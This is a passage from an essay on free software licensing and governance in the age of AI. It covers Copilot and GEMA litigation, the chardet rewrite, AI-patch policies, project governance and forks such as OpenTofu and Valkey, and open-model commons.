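*Doe v. GitHub* comes closest to testing how a free licence applies to a model's output. In 2022 several anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, which were trained on millions of projects on GitHub. They gave examples in which Copilot had reproduced their code almost word for word, without their names or licence terms.

The programmers relied on a US law against removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name or a copyright notice, from a work. On 16 September 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of this claim. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to bring the case. But he reasoned that Copilot creates a new work that never had a notice, rather than removing one from an existing copy. The court refused to consider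 a second theory, about the code that went into the models, because the programmers had forfeited it.

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) welcomed the ruling in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* as a refusal to stretch a narrow law. Oddly, the ruling means that cutting the author's name off a photocopy may break this law, but using a machine to type out the same page without the name does not.

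The court did not need to decide whether a near copy of a GPL function infringes copyright, because the programmers' remaining claims did not include ordinary copyright infringement. Its ruling therefore does not say that Copilot's users may ignore the GPL. The programmers still have two breach of contract claims, which were not part of the appeal. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* reports that the trial court let the claim over open source licences go ahead, and *Do as I Say, Not as I Code* (2025) describes how that court then paused the case for the appeal. As in the Vizio case, copyleft's supporters may get further by treating the licence as a contract.

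### Songs inside a model

A German court has gone further than American courts in finding that a model itself contains copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT could reproduce from simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich regional court ruled mostly for GEMA. It held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights, which legally made the model a copy of them, and that the European exception for text and data mining didn't cover this. It also held OpenAI responsible for the output, rather than the people typing the prompts. The judgment was open to appeal.

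The same court took this approach again in July 2026, when it ruled on GEMA's suit against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also holds an imperfect copy of the original. The court found infringement in the training, in the model itself, in offering the model to the public and in the model's output. A British court had reached the opposite conclusion about models in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

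If a German court found that an open-weights model could reproduce a GPL program, each download of the weights would include a copy of that program, and the developer would need permission to distribute it. The GPL might be the only permission available, and it could require the developer to license the whole model under the GPL. But the model would probably also have memorized code under other licences, some of them incompatible with the GPL and with one another, so no single licence for the model would satisfy them all.

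Even then, the model would not automatically become free. A court would normally order the developer to stop infringing and perhaps to pay damages. The developer can release its work as free software to keep distributing it, as NeXT did with its compiler. It can also train a new model without the program, or filter the output so that users never see the copied code.

### The Free Software Foundation's request to Anthropic

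The Free Software Foundation faced this choice between money and freedom when *Bartz v. Anthropic* ended in a settlement. Three authors had sued in 2024 over books that Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), from the authors' lawyers, notes that the deal covers only past acts, does not license future training, and leaves authors free to sue over a model's output.

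The FSF received a notice about the settlement because it holds copyright in *Free as in Freedom*, Sam Williams's biography of Stallman. Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* reports that the book was found in Anthropic's training data. The book is under the GNU Free Documentation License, which lets anyone use it for any purpose without paying.

In March 2026 the FSF responded by urging Anthropic and other developers to release their models in freedom. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *FSF urges AI vendors to liberate LLMs*, it asked them to give every user the complete training inputs, the model, the training settings and the source code. The FSF used much the same list the following month to criticize RAIL licences.

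The Free Software Foundation (FSF) said it would ask for user freedom as compensation "if the FSF were to participate in a lawsuit" and found its licence violated. The headline of Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* is misleading, because the statement it quotes describes only what the FSF would do in that case, and the FSF did not sue. The FSF added that it is a small organization and has to pick its battles.

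The request had almost no legal force. The FSF had one book among half a million works, and Anthropic could easily do without it. The book's licence also has no terms on releasing training data, so the FSF was asking for more than the licence requires. The request is still consistent with the purpose of copyleft. A $3,000 payment would compensate the FSF for a book it already lets people use free of charge, but it wouldn't give anyone control over the model.

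The FSF returned to the subject in November with *Aaron Swartz's legacy lives on, but who profits from it?* (O'Brien, 2026), which contrasts the $1.5 billion settlement with the criminal prosecution of Swartz, an activist who had downloaded millions of academic articles. O'Brien again calls on AI companies to give users freedom and control.

### Code without an author

A licence works only if somebody has rights to license. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), by the Free Software Foundation Europe, an independent sister organization of the FSF, explains why code written entirely by AI may have no owner. The US Copyright Office has asked since 1965 whether a person or a machine conceived and carried out the creative part of a work, and it confirmed this approach in January 2025. The EU has no specific law on the question, but its highest court requires a work to reflect a person's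 free and creative choices. Most member states agreed in 2024 that wholly AI-generated works don't qualify for copyright.

Using a machine does not in itself prevent someone from being an author. The FSFE draws on three American cases to show where the limit may lie:

- In 1884 the Supreme Court accepted that a photographer was an author, because he had chosen and arranged what the camera recorded.
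- In 1991 an appeals court treated a man as the author of a map collection although a printer had produced the copies, because the printer only carried out his exact directions.
- When a charity gave a sculptor detailed instructions for a statue, the courts regarded the instructions as ideas and the sculptor as the author.

The FSFE thinks that someone who writes a prompt usually resembles the charity. The model determines how the idea is expressed, and the same prompt can produce different code each time. Revising a prompt twenty times doesn't help much, since copyright doesn't reward effort. A Munich court refused protection for three AI-generated logos, but accepted that successive prompts might in some cases give the output enough of the user's personality to qualify.

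People can own their part of a work made partly with AI. The US Copyright Office protected the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and the arrangement of its pictures, but not the individual pictures, which its author had made with an image generator. Similarly, a programmer who designs a program's structure and writes some of its modules can own those parts even if a model wrote the rest. If she asks a model to correct errors in her own code, she may still own the result as long as her original expression is recognizable.

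Copyleft licenses lose more than permissive ones when nobody owns the copyright in a program. If Ana had produced her photo program with a single prompt and published it under the GPL, Ben could add his red-eye filter, sell the result and refuse to give Carla the source code. Because nobody would own the copyright, he wouldn't need Ana's permission, and she couldn't require him to share the source in return for it. If she had chosen the MIT License instead, she would have lost only the right to require that copies include the license notice.

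The result also varies between countries. British and Irish law treat the person who makes the "arrangements necessary" for a computer-generated work as its author, so Ana might own her program there. However, British courts have not applied this rule to modern AI. Ukraine gives developers and users a separate right in such output.

Some developers conclude that projects should refuse all AI-written code. soller, writing on a social network, argues that code in the public domain is neither open source nor free software, and that accepting it could make a project's licence unenforceable in the United States. The first claim is too strong, because the GNU Project counts public domain source code as free software without copyleft. Unenforceability is a real risk for a project whose code is mostly AI-generated. In a large program with many human authors, the GPL still protects the code they wrote,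 and anyone who copies the whole program must follow it.

Developers who use AI may have to prove which parts of their code they wrote. Americans must generally register a work before they can sue for infringement, and the Copyright Office expects them to disclose substantial AI-generated parts. For this reason, companies already record what their engineers contribute, according to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*.

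### The chardet rewrite

AI can also weaken copyleft on human-written code by making the code easy to replace. The best-known case is chardet, a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a milder form of copyleft. Proprietary programs may use an LGPL library, but modified versions of the library itself must stay under the licence.

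Dan Blanchard, chardet's longtime maintainer, wanted to get it into Python's standard library and blamed the LGPL for keeping it out. *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) points out that relicensing would normally have required the consent of everyone who had contributed code. OpenStreetMap spent almost three years on that kind of process. Blanchard instead used Anthropic's Claude to write a replacement, which he released under the MIT License as version 7.0.0 on 2 March 2026. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) reports that the new version is 96.8% accurate on 2,179 test files, 2.3 percentage points better than the previous version, and runs 41 times faster.

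In *Original chardet author disputes maintainers' relicensing claim as LGPL violation*, robin_reala quotes Pilgrim's objection that the maintainers "have no such right". Pilgrim argued that modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL, and that a rewrite by people who know the original well is not a clean-room rewrite. In a clean-room rewrite, one team describes what a program does and another team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program, so that there is evidence that nobody copied the original.

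In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard published evidence from his conversations with Claude. He concedes that Claude had chardet in its training data and that, despite his instructions, it read old source files in three sessions. But he says those files either defined the library's public interface or were mostly his own work, and that three measures of similarity found almost no overlap between the old and new code. Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version to use that licence. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he said that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified any protected expression from the old versions in the new one.

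Fontana has the better legal argument on this evidence. Copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does, and a clean room is only a way to prove that the new code was written independently. Reading the old code makes copying more likely, but anyone alleging infringement still has to identify what was copied. Blanchard has a stake in the results of his measurements, but the code is public, so his critics can run their own.

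Blanchard may also own too little of the code to license it, if Claude wrote nearly all of it. In a later change log, chardet (2026) credits the release to "Dan Blanchard via Claude" and lists it under 0BSD, a licence that doesn't even require users to keep the author's name. Ownership therefore hardly matters to chardet's users, who may do as they like with the code whether or not he owns it.

*The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) treats the dispute as a test of whether a language model can legitimately remove copyleft from code. It probably can legally, if the new code really is new. Copyleft has always depended on rewriting being more work than accepting the terms, and that is no longer true for a small library with thousands of test files. A larger program with a less exact specification is still harder to replace, but models are improving quickly, so a project shouldn't count on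 copyleft alone to keep a competitor from building a proprietary equivalent.

Free software has also benefited from the right to rewrite. GNU began as a replacement for Unix, and a rule that made chardet 7 illegal might have made parts of GNU illegal too. Developers can also use the same AI models to replace proprietary programs with free ones. Pilgrim's complaint is stronger as one about fairness within a project. Blanchard released the new code under chardet's name, so programs that depended on chardet received it when they upgraded, without anyone choosing a new library. If he had published it under another name, users could have compared the two and decided.

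### A procedure for AI-assisted patches

A project that receives AI-assisted code can't wait for the courts. In June 2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy published recommendations that it had drafted with volunteers, including Stefano Zacchiroli. They are advice rather than rules. Software Freedom Conservancy's *LLM-Backed Generative AI Recommendations Published By SFC* (2026) supports projects that refuse AI-assisted code, but mostly addresses people who have decided to use these tools or whose employers require them to. A project can turn its advice into the following procedure:

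1. Publish a policy. It should say whether the project accepts AI-assisted patches, and whether it has a separate place for "unattended" ones, which no person has checked. Without such a place, contributors should assume that unattended patches are unwelcome.
2. Require disclosure. The contributor names the AI system and its version and briefly describes how it helped. This goes into the commit log, the permanent record of changes, in a form that software can search.
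3. Make the contributor review the patch first. She should spend substantial time on it and understand it in depth, so that the maintainers aren't the first people to read it.
4. Keep the records. The contributor saves her prompts and notes, and the project archives them as if they were part of the source code.
5. Use the project's licence. Someone who points an AI tool at a copyleft program and asks for a patch must license her changes under the program's terms.

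The fourth step helps with the problem of proof. If the project later sues a company for copying its code, the prompts and notes may show which decisions a person made. They may also contain passwords or private messages, so contributors need to check them before publishing them.

For new programs, the Conservancy recommends "copyleft everything". It reasons that every widely used model has learned from copylefted code, so if a court ever decides that the output inherits copyleft, people who chose a permissive licence will have more to worry about. This precaution is easy to take but incomplete, because the output could resemble code under a different, incompatible copyleft licence. For that reason, the Conservancy wants to support work on a licence compatible with many others. The copyleft notice also has no effect on the generated parts if nobody owns the output.

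The procedure doesn't tell a maintainer whether a patch copies somebody else's code. The FSFE warns that in most countries people can infringe copyright without knowing it, and that liability generally falls on whoever distributes the copy. One LWN reader thought it was premature to base policies on the assumption that contributors can vouch for AI output. Another asked how often code written by people closely resembles existing code, since they also infringe by accident, but nobody in the discussion had a figure. A maintainer can at least search public code for the most distinctive lines of a long patch, and should do the same for patches written by people.

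Some projects ban AI-written contributions. Gentoo, a free operating system based on Linux, did so in 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. A ban is easy to explain and saves maintainers from assessing each patch, but it is hard to enforce because, as the FSFE notes, it is nearly impossible to tell whether a person or a model wrote a given line. A ban therefore mainly excludes people who admit to using AI, and gives others who use it a reason not to disclose it.

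### One patch to Ana's photo program

Suppose Ana wrote her program by hand and released it under the GPL. It shows some phone pictures sideways because it ignores the orientation stored in the file. Carla gives an AI coding tool the source code and asks for a fix. The tool writes 140 lines, and Carla rewrites 30 of them. The table shows what happens to her patch in a project that uses the Conservancy's procedure and in one that bans AI-written code.

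| Step | Project with the procedure | Project with a ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Carla names the tool and its version in the commit log and says that it wrote the first draft | Carla mentions the tool in her message, having missed the policy |
| Review | She tests pictures from four phones before sending the patch; Ana asks about mirrored images, and Carla corrects a mistake | Ana thanks her, explains the policy and declines the patch |
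| Records | The project archives Carla's prompts and notes | The project keeps her description of the fault |
| Licence | GPL, like the rest of the program | The project has nothing to license; Carla must use the GPL if she distributes her own changed version |
| Result | The next release shows the pictures upright | Somebody writes a new fix by hand, or the pictures stay sideways |

The polite refusal follows the Conservancy's advice that even projects with a ban should treat such a contributor like anyone whose first patch isn't good enough. Carla keeps all four freedoms. She can use her fix at home or publish a fork, but the GPL doesn't require Ana to accept the fix.

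In the project that accepts the patch, Carla probably owns the 30 lines she rewrote, and perhaps nobody owns the other 110. If Ben copies the whole program into a proprietary product, Ana can still enforce the GPL, because he has copied her code too. If he takes only the 110 lines, she probably can't stop him, but she loses very little. She would lose much more after ten years of such patches, when most of the program might be lines that nobody owns. She could at least use the commit log to see how far that had gone, and write the most valuable parts herself.

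Disclosure also helps if the patch turns out to contain someone else's code. Ana can search the log for other patches from the same version of the tool and check those first. If Carla had hidden her use of AI from the project that bans it, its maintainers would have the same code in their program with no record of where it came from.

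## Setting up who makes decisions

If Ana declines Carla's patch, the four freedoms let Carla publish a fork immediately. They give her no say over Ana's version, and no right to its name, its website or the server where its users look for updates. Somebody has to control those things, and a project can leave them with one person, hand them to a company or share them among contributors. The software is equally free in each case.

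| | Who makes the main decisions | How they get the position | Who owns the name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linux | Linus Torvalds, relying on maintainers for each part of the kernel | He started the project | Torvalds |
| Debian | Developers for their own packages; a leader, a committee and general votes for the rest | Developers elect the leader every year | Software in the Public Interest, a US non-profit |
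| Wikipedia | Editors for the articles; the Wikimedia Foundation for servers, staff and money | Editors choose administrators; community votes fill only part of the Foundation's board | The Wikimedia Foundation |
| Redis, a database program | The company of the same name | It owns the project | The company |
| The FSF | A board of directors | Present directors and some past ones elect them | The FSF |

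A programmer who wants to change Linux sends a patch to the maintainer of the part it changes, such as a family of network drivers. Maintainers pass on what they accept, and Torvalds merges it into the official version or refuses it. The process is quick, and everyone knows whom they have to convince. Contributors cannot vote him out, but many companies that disagree with him use their freedom to ship their own modified kernels.

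Wikipedia's editors settle the content of articles by discussion, its administrators can delete pages and block accounts, and on the English Wikipedia an elected Arbitration Committee rules on disputes about conduct. The Wikimedia Foundation controls the servers and the budget, so editors can write a strict policy on sources but can't decide how many engineers the Foundation hires. The 2009 licence vote took place because the Foundation chose to hold it.

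When a company owns a project, it usually employs most of the maintainers and controls the project's name. Users benefit from paid staff and a clear direction as long as the company's interests match theirs.

### Debian's constitution and its quorum

Debian has to govern about a thousand volunteers, and version 1.9 of its constitution obliges none of them to work for the project (Debian, 2022). Developers make decisions about their own work. The leader serves for one year, appoints delegates and handles urgent matters, but can't override a decision a delegate has already made. Only delegates can admit or expel developers, which keeps the leader from choosing who votes. A Technical Committee of up to eight people settles technical disputes as a last resort, and it needs a 3:1 majority to overrule a developer.

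Developers can overrule almost anyone through a general resolution. A developer needs five others to sponsor one. If ten sponsor a resolution against a decision by the leader, it can put that decision on hold immediately, and a quick vote then determines whether the decision stays on hold.

The constitution bases its quorum on a number called Q, which is half the square root of the number of developers. The quorum is three times Q. For 1,000 developers:

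- The square root of 1,000 is about 31.62, so Q is about 15.81.
- Three times 15.81 is about 47.4.
- An option therefore needs at least 48 developers who rank it above "None of the above".

The square root makes the quorum grow more slowly than the project. A group of 100 would need 15 people (15%), a group of 1,000 would need 48 (4.8%), and a group of 4,000 would need 95 (2.4%). Volunteers stop participating without resigning, so a quorum of half the members could prevent a large project from deciding anything. A low quorum carries the risk that a small, determined group might win a vote while other members are busy.

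Turnout in Debian's leader elections has been far above the quorum. Debian's published figures begin in 1999, when 60% of developers voted (Debian, 2026). The lowest turnout, 27.6% in 2016, was still almost six times the quorum. In April 2026, 347 of 1,039 developers voted (Giraud, 2026, *Debian Project Leader election 2026 is over, Sruthi Chandran elected!*). Chandran was the only candidate. A third of the members is a respectable turnout for an uncontested election, but a quorum cannot solve the problem of attracting only one candidate a year.

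Debian makes its most basic rules harder to change by requiring a 3:1 majority to amend its constitution, its Social Contract (Debian's promises to its users) or the Debian Free Software Guidelines. In an August 2026 vote on contributors' use of language models, the proposal to write a ban into the Social Contract easily met the quorum with 144 votes, but 257 developers preferred "None of the above", according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026). Voters ranked eight proposals, and the count compared them in pairs. The winner, which leaves responsibility with each contributor, beat all the others. This method suits a ballot with several similar proposals because they don't take votes from one another.

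Debian (2026) lists its name as a trademark of Software in the Public Interest, a separate organization that also holds funds for the project. Debian's constitution gives that organization no authority over the project's decisions.

These rules took years to develop. In *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (2007), Siobhán O'Mahony and Fabrizio Ferraro followed Debian from 1993 to 2006, combining a history of the project with statistics on its developers. They found that members first created formal authority and then limited it by democratic means, which let them experiment with how much power a leader should have. Members' idea of leadership eventually broadened to value building the organization as well as technical work. The study covers a single, unusually argumentative project, but it suggests that founders should make their rules easy to revise.

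### A board that its supporters can't vote out

The founders of the Free Software Foundation (FSF) rejected elections by supporters, and its directors explain why in *Anchoring the FSF in its values* (2025). In 1985 many people liked GNU's programs without caring about freedom. The founders feared that such people would join, outvote them and drop the mission. After 1998, supporters of open source might have done the same. The directors add that companies could now pay thousands of people to join. They argue that governments must be democratic because they have broad power over people, but that "activist organizations should be steady in their mission".

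The founders' lawyer told them that members had to elect the board, so they made the directors the voting members. Some former directors keep their votes. Donors become associate members, who have no vote.

This arrangement has kept the FSF's position stable, but it also protects directors from pressure by supporters. Stallman left the board in 2019 amid criticism of his conduct and remarks, and returned in 2021. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) urged the voting members to call a special meeting and reconsider his return. Donors who agreed with the EFF could only complain or stop giving.

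The FSF has since let more people take part in its governance, though the voting members keep control. The Free Software Foundation's *Eko K. A. Owen joins the FSF board* (2025) reports that unionized staff have chosen one of its directors since 2021, most recently Owen. The foundation's *FSF associate members to assist in review of current board members* (2024) describes the board's invitation to associate members to discuss the sitting directors.

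The Open Source Initiative (OSI) appears more democratic because its members elect eight of its twelve directors, but its *Elections of the Board of Directors* (2014, updated March 2025) describes the results as advisory.

The directors' argument for a self-appointing board is strongest for a pressure group, since people who dislike the group can found another. It is weaker when others depend on the organization. Many authors license their programs under the GPL "or any later version", as Wikipedia's contributors did with the GFDL, so the FSF's board can offer new terms for software written by people who never had a vote. A self-appointing board would be a poor choice for running a community's only map or encyclopedia, unless contributors have some other way to stop the board.

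### What growth does to a project

Elections don't prevent a few people from gathering most of the power. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy": as democratic organizations grow, a small group comes to rule them. Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested this in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), using the complete editing histories of 683 wikis, mostly about subjects such as games and television series. As each wiki gained contributors, they tracked how often it appointed new administrators, how active its administrators were, and how often administrators undid the work of experienced editors.

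On average, the law held. The earliest members kept most of the formal positions, did more of the administrative work and used their authority against experienced contributors, while newcomers found it harder to gain authority. The study shows that these patterns were associated with growth, but it can't establish whether the early administrators were protecting themselves or just knew the job best.

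The English Wikipedia lost roughly a third of its active editors in the years after 2007. To find out why, Aaron Halfaker and three colleagues had people judge the first edits of newcomers from different years. Their paper, *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), found that the share of newcomers who meant well had barely changed since 2006. But experienced editors were rejecting more of the newcomers' work, increasingly with the help of automated tools, and newcomers whose first edits were rejected were less likely to stay. Wikipedia's written policies had also become harder to change, particularly for newer editors.

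Wikipedia's editors had good reason to use these tools, because vandalism had grown along with the site. Still, a project can measure the side effects by counting how many well-meant first contributions it turns down and how many of those contributors come back. It can also limit terms. Debian's constitution makes the longest-serving members of its Technical Committee step down, usually after about five years, and wait a year before returning.

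### Forking as a vote of no confidence

People who can't vote out a project's leader can copy the code and start a separate project, called a fork. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Dawn Foster, 2024) quotes the programmer David Wheeler, who compares a fork to a vote of no confidence in a parliament, because the people who fork a project ask its other developers to abandon the current leaders. In 2004, after a licence change, most developers of the graphics system XFree86 moved to a fork called X.Org, and development of the original stopped.

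The possibility of a fork can restrain leaders even when nobody starts one, as long as they believe somebody could. But this threat is weaker than it sounds. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies moved from free to nonfree licences between 2018 and late 2024, and found only five lasting forks. No fork followed when the database company MongoDB changed its licence in 2018.

Companies that change a program's licence usually argue that cloud providers such as Amazon sell access to the program and contribute too little in return. HashiCorp and Redis both gave this kind of reason. Investors who want higher profits also press for the change.

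HashiCorp makes Terraform, which companies use to set up and manage their servers from written instructions. On 10 August 2023, HashiCorp announced that it was moving its products from the Mozilla Public License to the Business Source License (Edge, 2023, *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF*). The new licence restricts commercial competitors. HashiCorp said people could still use Terraform in products that they didn't sell or support for money (InfoQ, 2023). The change affected companies that sold a competing hosted version of Terraform, but not a bank that used it to run its own servers.

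Several such competitors published a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse the change. They received no reply by 25 August and announced a fork, now called OpenTofu, which the Linux Foundation hosts.

Redis keeps data in a computer's memory so that websites can fetch it quickly. In 2018 the company behind it promised that the program would always stay under the permissive BSD licence, but on 20 March 2024 the company switched it to two nonfree licences. Eight days later, outside contributors launched a fork called Valkey, also at the Linux Foundation.

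The table combines Foster's 2024 figures with the first-year totals in Foster (2026), *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*. It counts only people who made at least five commits (recorded changes) in the period.

| | Terraform and OpenTofu | Redis and Valkey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company's contributors in the year before | 21, with 82% of commits | 6, with 28% |
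| Outside contributors in the year before | 2, with 1% | 12, with 54% |
| Outside contributors to the original afterwards | 2 in the first year | None in the first six months |
| Contributors to the fork in its first year | 31 people at 11 organizations | 52 people at 13 companies |
| Of these, people who had worked on the original | None | 22 |

HashiCorp lost almost no contributors because very few came from outside the company. OpenTofu's programmers had to learn the code from scratch, which shows that a fork can start without any of the original developers. Redis lost all its regular outside contributors, including employees of Amazon, Alibaba and Ericsson, and many of them took their knowledge to Valkey.

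Pledges are a poor guide to a fork's strength. The Linux Foundation reported pledges to OpenTofu from more than 140 organizations, and a commitment of at least 18 full-time developers for five years. In the first year, people at 11 organizations made five or more commits, and one company, Spacelift, wrote 55% of the added lines. If Spacelift stopped contributing, OpenTofu would be in trouble, whatever its governance rules.

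### What happened to the users, and Redis's return

Users had to decide at short notice whether they could accept the new terms. Dawn Foster finds that people still use both the originals and the forks, but the originals have lost some users, especially to the two forks hosted by a foundation. She judges this by how many people bookmark or copy each project on GitHub. This measure is rough because a company can run Redis on 5,000 servers without bookmarking anything.

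Many Linux distributions (complete systems built around the Linux kernel) replaced Redis with Valkey, according to Larabel (2025) in *Redis 8.0 Released*. Some users therefore switched without deciding to, because someone who installs a database from such a distribution gets the one its maintainers chose.

On 1 May 2025, just over 13 months after its 2024 licence change, Redis added the Affero GPL as a licence option. Trollope (2025), the company's chief executive, argues in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* that the 2024 change achieved its goal, because Amazon and Google now maintain their own fork. He concedes that it "hurt our relationship with the Redis community". Redis creator Salvatore Sanfilippo, who had rejoined the company in November 2024, wrote as antirez that he was happy to see Redis become open source again and hoped he had contributed a little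 to the decision.

Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, had likewise dropped its free licence in 2021 and added the Affero GPL in August 2024, after Amazon had built up the fork OpenSearch. Neither company has attributed its decision to its fork, but losing contributors and users to a free competitor probably weakened the case for staying nonfree. Foster also cites an analysis by RedMonk that found no evidence that such licence changes improve a company's financial results.

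The forks did not merge back into the original projects. Redis is free software again, but the companies that left have little reason to put their work back under one vendor's control.

A project can make relicensing harder from the start. Some companies ask contributors to sign an agreement that lets the company relicense their work. The usual alternative is a Developer Certificate of Origin, in which contributors only confirm that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. If that licence is copyleft and the project has many copyright holders, the company would then need everyone's consent to relicense, as OpenStreetMap did. The certificate alone would not have made it harder to relicense Redis, because Redis used the permissive BSD licence.

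Foster recommends projects that belong to a neutral foundation and whose maintainers come from several organizations. This removes a single company's power over the licence, but the company can keep other kinds of power. Linkerd, a tool for managing traffic between programs, belongs to a foundation, yet its main sponsor, Buoyant, put the stable ready-to-run releases behind a paywall. Perforce kept the licence of its server management tool Puppet but made development private, which led to a fork called OpenVox. Someone choosing a program for the next ten years should therefore check who employs the maintainers and who publishes the releases, as well as the licence.

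### What a fork cannot copy

Anyone can copy Terraform's last free version in minutes, but a fork also needs willing people who understand the code, answer questions and fix security holes. Amazon, unlike most groups of dissatisfied volunteers, could assign its own employees to its fork, OpenSearch. In OpenSearch's first year, seven Amazon employees and only two outsiders made ten or more commits.

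Wikipedia's text is just as easy to copy, but its readers and editors mostly stay with the original site. In 2002 many of the Spanish edition's editors left, partly because they feared the site would carry advertising, and started the Enciclopedia Libre. It was larger than the Spanish Wikipedia for a time, then fell far behind. Their departure may still have helped keep advertising off Wikipedia, which has never carried any.

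A live database is harder to fork than a program because it goes out of date. If a bridge in Ghent closes a month after someone copies OpenStreetMap, a mapper will probably record the closure in the original, not in the copy. The fork can import such changes while the two licences are compatible, but it then depends on the project it left, and somebody has to resolve every conflict between the two versions. Mappers who rejected OpenStreetMap's licence change started a fork called FOSM under the old licence. It could keep the data that OpenStreetMap removed, but it couldn't import what mappers later added under the new licence, and it stayed very small.

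A public copy shouldn't include data such as passwords, private messages and the records administrators use to trace abusive accounts. A fork has to rebuild these itself.

Copying an AI model's weights takes hours and gives the fork all the model's current abilities. Improving the model beyond what fine-tuning allows takes computing power, which nobody can copy. Training even the largest Olmo 3 model costs millions of dollars, not counting salaries or failed experiments, and Kimi K3 is far larger. When Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and K3, users could keep K2 on the old terms but had no realistic way to build their own K3. The right to fork therefore lets users keep the models they already have, but gives them very little influence over later ones.

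Designers of a shared system can estimate how well forking will protect its users by asking how hard it would be for them to leave. A single leader is usually fine for a small code library. Where leaving is hard, contributors need votes, published accounts or another way to challenge decisions from the inside.

### Who decides about an open model

Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, studied how people work together on open language models. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. The projects were run by volunteer groups, research institutes, start-ups and large technology companies, and their governance ranged from central control by a company to loosely organized volunteer efforts. The sample is diverse but small, with about one developer per project, so it shows what arrangements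 exist better than how common or successful they are.

Projects tended to work with a few selected partners early on and with many more people after release. By then, the training data, languages and model size are already fixed. Outsiders can fine-tune the model and report faults, but they can't affect those choices until the next model, if there is one.

The community around a released model is also less stable than that around a program. Research reviewed by Linåker and colleagues found that developers gather around a new model and soon leave for a newer one, and that 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads. Debian's developers could spend 13 years working out their rules, but developers who soon leave for another model are unlikely to write a constitution.

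BigScience shows that a large group can take part earlier. More than 1,000 people from 66 countries and 250 organizations worked on BLOOM and its training data. Hugging Face coordinated the work, which used a French public supercomputer. Marin, a newer project, opens its whole research process from the first day and reviews proposed changes in public, as software projects do. Such projects still need someone to provide the computers, and that provider can decide whether there will be another model.

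In *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, Christopher Foster (2025) argues that firms open their models as a market strategy, and that this can keep businesses that build on them dependent. He also expects those businesses to learn from the models and perhaps catch up. His argument is mainly theoretical, but Kimi K3's licence fits it well, since small companies may build on the model freely and large hosting companies have to negotiate.

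### Ostrom's principles beside the four freedoms

People often call free software and open models a commons, meaning a resource that a community shares. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied commons such as irrigation systems, fisheries and forests, some of which communities had managed for centuries. She argued that, contrary to common belief, shared resources can avoid collapse from overuse without an owner or a government taking control. Collapse happens under open access, where anyone may take as much as they like. The lasting commons had members and rules, and she identified eight principles that they tended to follow. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies these principles to AI.

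| Ostrom's principle | What the four freedoms provide |
| --- | --- |
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its members | Anyone may take a copy; nothing on who belongs to the project |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match benefits with contributions | Users owe no work or money |
| People affected by the rules can help change them | Users can change their own copies, but not the project's rules |
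| Monitoring by members or people accountable to them | Anyone can inspect the source code, but not the servers or the leaders' conduct |
| Penalties that increase with the offence | Nothing, although GPL 3 gives first offenders time to correct a violation |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Nothing |
| Governments respect the members' right to organize | Nothing; this depends on the law |
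| Several layers of organization for large systems | Nothing, though people may divide and recombine the software |

The lists overlap so little because they deal with different dangers. Ostrom's villagers could run out of fish or water, but copying a program doesn't use it up, so copies don't need rationing and freedom 2 rightly leaves out her first principle. A community does have to manage maintainers' time, server capacity and computing power, because these do run out. Ostrom and Charlotte Hess made a similar point about knowledge in general in 2007.

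A project can therefore keep its copies open to everyone and draw its boundary around the people who make decisions, as Debian does. In April 2026 Debian had 1,039 voters and far more users, who have the four freedoms but cannot vote. This only partly meets Ostrom's third principle, because Debian's decisions affect those users too. However, users can become developers or leave with a copy.

For Garrido-Merchán, collective decision-making separates a commons from a company's property or a state's rules. By that test, open weights alone don't make a commons. DeepSeek V4-Pro's MIT License, for example, gives everyone all four freedoms over the weights, but DeepSeek alone decides what the next model will learn, when it will appear and on what terms. Users have no vote, no shared duties and no body that settles disputes, so Ostrom would have classed the model as open access rather than a commons.

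BLOOM is almost the reverse. A large community built it, which brings it much closer to a commons, but its licence restricts use, so it is not free. Evidently, a project can be free without being a commons, and vice versa.

One could object that the test is too strict, since users of V4-Pro can fine-tune it, host it and form their own groups around it without asking DeepSeek. A consortium could even turn its own version into a commons by setting rules for governing it. Whether V4-Pro itself is a commons hardly matters to many users. A firm that wants to sort its email for two years needs only a model that works and a licence that nobody can revoke. It matters more to users who will depend on future versions.

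### Forty hospitals and one model

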